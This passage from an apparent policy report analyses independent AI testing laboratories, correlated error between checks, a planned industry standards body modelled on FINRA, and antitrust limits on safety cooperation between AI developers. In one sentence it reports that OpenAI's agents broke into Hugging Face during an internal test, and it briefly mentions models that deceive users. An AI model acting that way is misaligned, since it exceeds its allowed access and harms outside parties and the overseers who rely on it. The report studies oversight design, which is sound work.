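To catch false alarms, a regulator could require a second, independent test to confirm the laboratory's warnings before acting on them. Suppose the laboratory tests 20 models a year, of which two are too dangerous to release. If it misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, it will flag an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year, so half of its warnings will be wrong. If the second test has the same error rates, false alarms fall to 0.18 a year, but the number of dangerous models stopped also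 falls, from 1.8 to 1.62. The regulator could delay a flagged release during the second test instead of immediately banning or approving it.

### Adding a laboratory or replacing developers' checks

Governments would also have to decide whether developers should continue their own tests. Suppose a developer's tests and a laboratory's tests each miss 10% of dangers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of dangers get past both, as in the example of INPO and the NRC. If half of each one's misses have a shared cause, 5.25% get past both (0.05 + 0.05²).

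Now suppose all the developers close their testing teams and the laboratory hires the best staff, which halves its miss rate to 5%. Without a second check, 5% of dangers go unnoticed. The laboratory also makes the same mistakes for every developer.

The table extends the example to a danger present in three developers' models, on the assumption that if the laboratory misses the danger in one, it misses it in all three.

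| Arrangement | Missed at a given developer | Missed at all three |
|---|---|---|
| Separate developer checks, no laboratory | 10% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory added, all misses unrelated | 1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory added, half of everyone's misses shared | 5.25% | About 5% |
| Better laboratory replaces developer checks | 5% | 5% |

Replacement looks slightly better than the third arrangement for any one developer, but only because the laboratory is twice as good. If the laboratory could reach that standard while developers kept their own checks, the result would be better than either arrangement. The joint miss rate would be about 2.7% if half of the laboratory's misses were shared with the developer. Replacement therefore makes sense only if the laboratory cannot improve without taking the developers' staff, and if it and the developers would have shared a large proportion of their misses anyway.

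Developers also need safety staff for reasons not reflected in these numbers. A laboratory may find that a model deceives its users, but the developer has to find the cause and change the training. A company without its own experts might unknowingly follow advice from the laboratory that does not suit its model. Joint appointments could bring more expertise into the laboratory without leaving the companies short of it.

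### Los Alamos and Livermore

A single government can also pay for two laboratories that check each other, as the United States does for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that work on the hydrogen bomb needed a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers objected, partly because a second laboratory would take talent away from Los Alamos, but the Commission opened one at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

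Competition was slow to bring results. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened, and Livermore's first two devices, tested in 1953, largely failed. Livermore later became a strong competitor and designed the compact warhead for the navy's Polaris missile.

Both laboratories now work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. They share data from past nuclear tests and rely on the same factories, and Sandia National Laboratories develops non-nuclear parts for both. But each has its own weapon designers and simulation software, and each is responsible for particular warheads.

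The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so its nuclear weapons laboratories use inspections, smaller experiments and simulations to judge whether old warheads still work. Every year the laboratories' directors report on the weapons' safety and reliability. Experts from one laboratory also independently assess the other's warheads, and panels called red teams challenge the conclusions.

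The National Academies examined these arrangements in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). They found that peer review was generally healthy but that design competition had become rare since the Cold War. To keep all the skills of weapon design in use, they recommended that the laboratories again compete to design weapons, up to building and testing a prototype without a nuclear explosion. The prototypes would not enter the arsenal.

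For an AI laboratory, this suggests that reviewers need to do original work. If one laboratory built all the tests and the other only read its reports, the second would gradually lose the ability to spot a bad test. Each should design its own tests and record its results before seeing the other's, even though some of the work will overlap.

The comparison is imperfect because Los Alamos and Livermore design the weapons they review, so in that respect they are more like two AI developers than two outside testers. They also do not compete for customers, which makes it easier to share secrets. Because much of their review is classified, outsiders cannot tell how often one laboratory has caught a serious mistake by the other. Both check their simulations against the same old test data, so a gap in that data could mislead both.

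Two AI laboratories could have a similar problem. In the earlier example, adding a second laboratory with a 10% miss rate would cut the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1% if all misses were unrelated, but only from 5.25% to about 5.01% if half of everyone's misses had the same cause. The second laboratory would be worth its cost only if it used different methods, data and contractors.

### Capture, delay and complacency

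Developers could gain too much influence over a public laboratory because they know most about their own models and employ most of the experts. Mint reports that AISI's technical staff of more than 100 includes people who came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these people, like some private evaluators, may share the assumptions of the industry or hope to return to it.

A public laboratory would still be less dependent on developers than many private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the money did not affect the evaluators' independence. With public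 funding and compulsory access, a company could not punish a laboratory for an unwelcome report by withdrawing money or access. Waiting periods before staff could join a company they had tested would reduce the influence of possible job offers.

The government could also influence the results, for example by keeping embarrassing findings secret. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for classified testing, which keeps dangerous details secret but makes it harder for outsiders to notice a biased conclusion. An international laboratory would be less exposed to pressure from any one government, although its members could still disagree about whose companies to favour.

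Slowness is a more immediate problem. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, nearly a year could pass before Congress received the first plan, while developers would continue to release new models. A laboratory that waited for a finished model might have only days to test it. It could instead test versions during training, then concentrate on what had changed by release. Developers would need to give it continuing access and warn it of major changes. If a model could not go on sale until the tests ended, the laboratory would also need enough staff to prevent a queue.

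A laboratory could make developers complacent if they expected it to catch whatever they missed. But if its misses were unrelated to theirs, a developer's miss rate would have to rise from 10% to 50% before the two checks together did as badly as the better laboratory that replaced them.

The danger is greater when the laboratory covers only some risks, as the ATOMIC Act's programme would. Suppose it tests for 60% of risks and misses 10% of those. If the developer's own miss rate then rises from 10% to 25% for all risks, the two together miss 11.5%, compared with the 10% the developer missed alone before the laboratory existed.

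The laboratory could discourage this by requiring each developer to submit its own findings before seeing the official ones. A developer that had missed obvious problems would then have to explain why. Comparing the two lists could also show roughly how many dangers both had missed. If the developer found 45 dangers and the laboratory found 40, with 36 on both lists, the estimated total would be about 45 × 40 / 36, or 50, assuming the searches were independent. Together they would have found 49, leaving about one undiscovered. The estimate would not count dangers that neither could recognise, so it would still be 50 even if there were five more of these.

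## A joint standards body and antitrust law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write common safety standards for frontier AI. The industry would probably pay for most of it. Unlike a public laboratory, it would not need government funding or a law giving it access to every developer's models. Because the three companies compete, antitrust law limits what they can agree on, and the same limits apply to the other ways of pooling safety work.

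### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and in July 2026 proposed an American body that would examine the strongest models before the public could use them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the money would probably have to come from industry so that the body could attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

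The US government considered a similar plan. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the Trump administration might set up a watchdog modelled on FINRA. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google.

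The federal version then stalled. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

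The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. One news aggregator has since reported a formal launch, but neither the companies nor any established news organisation appears to have confirmed it, so as of early December 2026 the Standards Authority is best treated as a plan.

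It is also unclear whether the body would test models itself. Hassabis's organisation would have, but the functions reported in September only require the body to write standards and approve the people who apply them. A body that ran tests would need computing power and access to every member's unreleased models, so it would be a private version of the public laboratory. A body that only wrote standards would be cheaper and hold fewer secrets, but it would learn less about whether its standards worked because it would depend on reports from developers and auditors.

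The companies have made overlapping promises elsewhere. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six signatories of the voluntary White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They may therefore choose auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify them.

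### What FINRA can do and what it missed

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that brokers fund through fees. Almost every American firm that sells securities to the public has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals against its penalties.

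The AI companies plan to copy only part of the INPO model. Without a law, their body could not make anyone join, and a developer it expelled could keep releasing models. It would also lack the backing of a public regulator, which INPO gets from the NRC.

Even with compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, FINRA missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, used his brokerage to sell about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Bernard Madoff ran a fraudulent investment business in New York for decades. The schemes collapsed within a few months of each other, and in 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board published a review of what its inspectors had overlooked.

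The committee found that between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. The predecessor's staff did not investigate fully, partly because they had authority only over securities and doubted that a foreign bank's certificates counted. FINRA had regularly inspected Madoff's brokerage, but the fraud was in his investment advice business, which FINRA had no power to inspect. The committee still thought that inspectors had seen facts they should have followed up. It recommended better training in detecting fraud, and FINRA set up a specialised office for this.

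The SEC did have authority over Madoff's advice business, but it also missed the fraud, despite several detailed complaints. Closeness to the industry may have contributed, although that is harder to show. Madoff was a respected figure and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market when FINRA's predecessor owned it.

The Standards Authority's powers could have a similar gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a standard that covered only whether a finished model was fit for release would not have prevented the breach. An incident-reporting standard would have applied only after the breach.

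Brokers have pooled rule-writing, inspection and enforcement through FINRA while remaining separate businesses with their own customers. The 2009 review shows that a limit on what a shared inspector may examine applies to every firm it inspects, and that a dishonest firm can commit fraud in the areas the inspector may not examine. The review was not designed to measure how much fraud FINRA prevents.

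### One test for everyone

Common standards would improve the weakest developers most. A company with a small safety team might release a model without checking whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. A common standard would require the check, and customers could see which companies had passed. The standard would also stop a careful developer from losing business to a rival that had skipped the check.

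But once a test determines whether a model is acceptable, developers have a reason to prepare for that test and less reason to pay for others. If the test fails to detect a danger, every developer can pass it honestly and still release a dangerous model. Certifying auditors could create the same problem, because auditors all required to learn one approved method would tend to miss the same things. Using auditors from different firms would then add little independence.

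How much this matters depends partly on whether a standard sets a required outcome or prescribes a method. A standard that sets an outcome might require that the model give a novice no significant help in making a pathogen, and let each developer decide how to show this. A standard that prescribes a method would specify the test questions, the instructions given to the model and the passing score.

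Standards that prescribe methods make results easier to compare, and would have prevented much of the gap between the three institutes' reading scores in 2024. Unlike the detailed specification that the UCLA programmers followed, standards that prescribe outcomes instead let developers use different methods, and so make different mistakes.

However, a developer that can choose its own test method can also choose a lenient one. Suppose a dangerous model has a 15% chance of passing any one test, and the tests' errors are independent. If a developer tries three tests and reports only the best result, the model has a 38.6% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.85³). The table applies these invented numbers to three developers whose models are equally dangerous.

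| Rule | Chance that a given developer's model passes | Chance that all three pass |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same prescribed test | 15% | 15% |
| Each developer commits in advance to a different test | 15% | 0.3% |
| Each developer tries three tests of its own and reports the best result | 38.6% | 5.7% |

The first row assumes that a gap in the common test affects all three models alike. Letting developers choose a test afterwards makes each model less safe than a common test would, but also makes all three less likely to fail together. If developers commit to their tests in advance and report every result, they keep the benefit of different methods but can't pick the best score. The auditor would then need enough expertise to judge an unfamiliar test, which is harder than checking a score against a pass mark.

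A prescribed test also goes out of date sooner than a required outcome, which can stay the same while the tests change. At the pace of progress that AISI estimated in February, a hacking test that the Standards Authority revised only once a year could be far too easy by the next revision.

So far, the three companies have shared only the work of planning the Standards Authority. If they launch it, they will share standards and a system for approving auditors, but keep their models, training and safety teams separate. The Authority has not yet produced any benefit or shared failure. The main risk is a gap in a standard that all the members and their auditors rely on.

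### How antitrust law treats cooperation between rivals

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Since almost every contract restrains trade, courts have long read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. An informal understanding between competitors can be enough to break the law.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing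 that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Antitrust penalties are severe enough to make companies cautious. Price-fixing and similar agreements can be crimes, and anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss. If an illegal agreement cost customers $500 million, the companies could owe them $1.5 billion.

Safety is a weaker defence than it might seem. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The court refused to consider this because, under the rule of reason, courts judge how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying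 that competition made them careless.

Standards bodies are generally lawful, but their members can misuse them. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that a widely used fire safety code would approve plastic pipe. They recruited more than 200 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change. The Supreme Court later ruled that the legal protection for lobbying governments did not cover this campaign, even though many state and local governments adopted the code as law. A large AI developer could similarly favour a safety standard that its own models met easily and a competitor's did not.

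Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and later extended, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, anyone who sues them can recover only the actual loss. A 2004 amendment gives standards organisations similar protection, but it does not cover the companies that take part. To qualify, the organisation must have open procedures, balanced representation and a right of appeal, which a body run by three companies might lack.

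The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law. In 2014, they issued a statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, because such information is usually technical and differs from prices or business plans. The statement is guidance on how the two agencies see the law, and it does not stop private lawsuits. In 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

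FINRA also has a legal protection that the AI body would lack. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates set by the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. Agreements made through FINRA can benefit from the same principle. If the AI companies went ahead without government oversight, they would lose a public check on their standards and a possible legal defence.

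### Which designs carry the most legal risk

No court has ruled on safety cooperation between frontier developers, so any ranking of the legal risks is a rough judgement. The table starts with the arrangement that carries the least legal risk.

| Arrangement | Possible harm to competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a rival about a jailbreak or an open test network | Very little, if the warning is purely technical | Low |
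| Joint research and common tests | Members may agree to do less research of their own | Low to moderate |
| Lending staff or testing a rival's unreleased model | Companies learn each other's plans and launch dates | Moderate |
| Voluntary standards | Large companies may shape them to suit their own products | Moderate |
| Standards a company must meet to find customers or auditors | Smaller companies may be shut out | Moderate to high |
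| Agreeing to hold back models until developers fix a specific danger | Customers wait longer for better products | High |
| Agreeing on release dates or the general pace of development | Companies stop competing to improve their products | Highest |

An arrangement's antitrust risk can depend on its details. A warning, for example, becomes riskier if it mentions when a company plans to launch the affected model. An outside evaluator or standards body can reduce the risk by collecting confidential information from each company and telling the others only what they need for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's legal terms for information sharing have a similar purpose.

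In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an agreement of the riskiest kind. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits on their models' capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, while one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2.

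Developers that kept to such limits would be agreeing not to sell better products, which is close to an agreement to limit output. A common limit based on perplexity could also mislead them all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions. Pachocki would also use other measurements, which should help if they do not share this weakness.

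A developer can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It could publish its limit and its reasons, and others could decide independently to do the same. A promise to stop only if competitors also stop is riskier, because it looks like an offer to agree. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be following a legal requirement rather than an agreement among themselves.

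### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on coordination between companies, so he has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers work together on safety. According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies doubt the idea because it could strengthen the largest developers.

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty discourages even useful cooperation. Just Security makes this case, adding that companies under pressure to release more capable models have less time to build safeguards. There is some evidence for the first point. Uncertainty about antitrust law reportedly limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told each other about rivals copying their models, even though the agencies' 2014 statement treats sharing information about this kind of technical threat as low-risk.

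OpenAI reportedly thinks that developers can cooperate on safety without an antitrust waiver, while Amodei thinks that an agreement on pace needs one. Both could be right if the companies have different agreements in mind, since technical warnings and well-designed standards may not need a waiver even if an agreement on pace does.

The Justice Department has reportedly offered to meet the companies. Companies can also formally submit a plan to the department, which then states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, the department said it had no intention of challenging a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. AI developers could ask for a similar letter about the Standards Authority. This would give them some reassurance, but customers, competitors and state governments could still sue.

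FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The worry applies equally to private standards that large companies write. His agency is also investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

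Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them, who should have a say and whom they should protect. Cohere later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing an international declaration committing them to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez objects more to the large companies' control over standards than to standards themselves.

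Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, but so do the companies he criticises. Suppose meeting a standard costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. The standard could drive the smaller company out of the market even if nobody intended it to. Lighter requirements for less capable models would help, as would giving smaller companies a vote on the rules. If smaller companies use different training methods, keeping them in business also preserves some variety in how AI systems can fail.

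### The Banks-Schiff bill

A bill before Congress would provide much of the waiver that Amodei wants. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions from antitrust law.

The first exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance to deal with certain AI security risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the exemption could cover secondments and shared computing facilities as well as warnings. The second would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. The department would not have to approve the agreement, and it would keep the notice secret.

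The bill covers only some dangers:

- theft, copying or military use of AI by certain foreign countries, including China;
- substantial help with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI systems that improve themselves in ways that create a substantial risk of any of these;
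- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those foreign countries.

A shared standard on bioweapons could therefore qualify, while one against sycophancy probably could not.

The protection also has limits. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for other purposes. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. This could be hard to prove for an agreement on pace, because a joint delay might also save the companies money. The exemption is a defence in court, so it would not prevent a lawsuit. It also would not protect the companies from European Union competition law.

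Even if the companies proved their good faith, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. This is the part of the bill most relevant to correlated error, because the government could use it against an agreement that made every developer rely on one inadequate test. The government would have to understand the test well enough to prove that it was inadequate.

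The sponsors mostly present the bill as protection against China. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) says that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Agreements to delay AI are the most far-reaching conduct the bill would allow, but the list of key provisions in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) does not mention them.

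The same press release says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill's text, those prohibitions apply only to the exemption for sharing information and assistance. An agreement to delay a model would still have to be almost exclusively for reducing a listed risk, which should rule out most abuses. But critics who worry about a cartel have more reason to object to the exemption for these agreements than to the one for technical warnings.

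Google supports the bill and said it would help the industry collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argued that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse would be useful, because a company that withholds a warning for commercial reasons can cite antitrust law instead. But the bill only permits sharing, so a company could still stay silent without explaining why.

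A month before Banks and Schiff introduced their bill, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The exemption would not apply if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anti-competitive. This would better protect the public from a cartel but leave companies less certain that they were exempt.

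Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the defence bill. They had secured a narrow one earlier in the year, but it appears to have been dropped in later negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had still not settled the final text on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on chip exports to China. The exemption could in principle return before the final vote. If it does not, and Congress does not pass the Banks-Schiff bill separately, that bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its supporters will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers.
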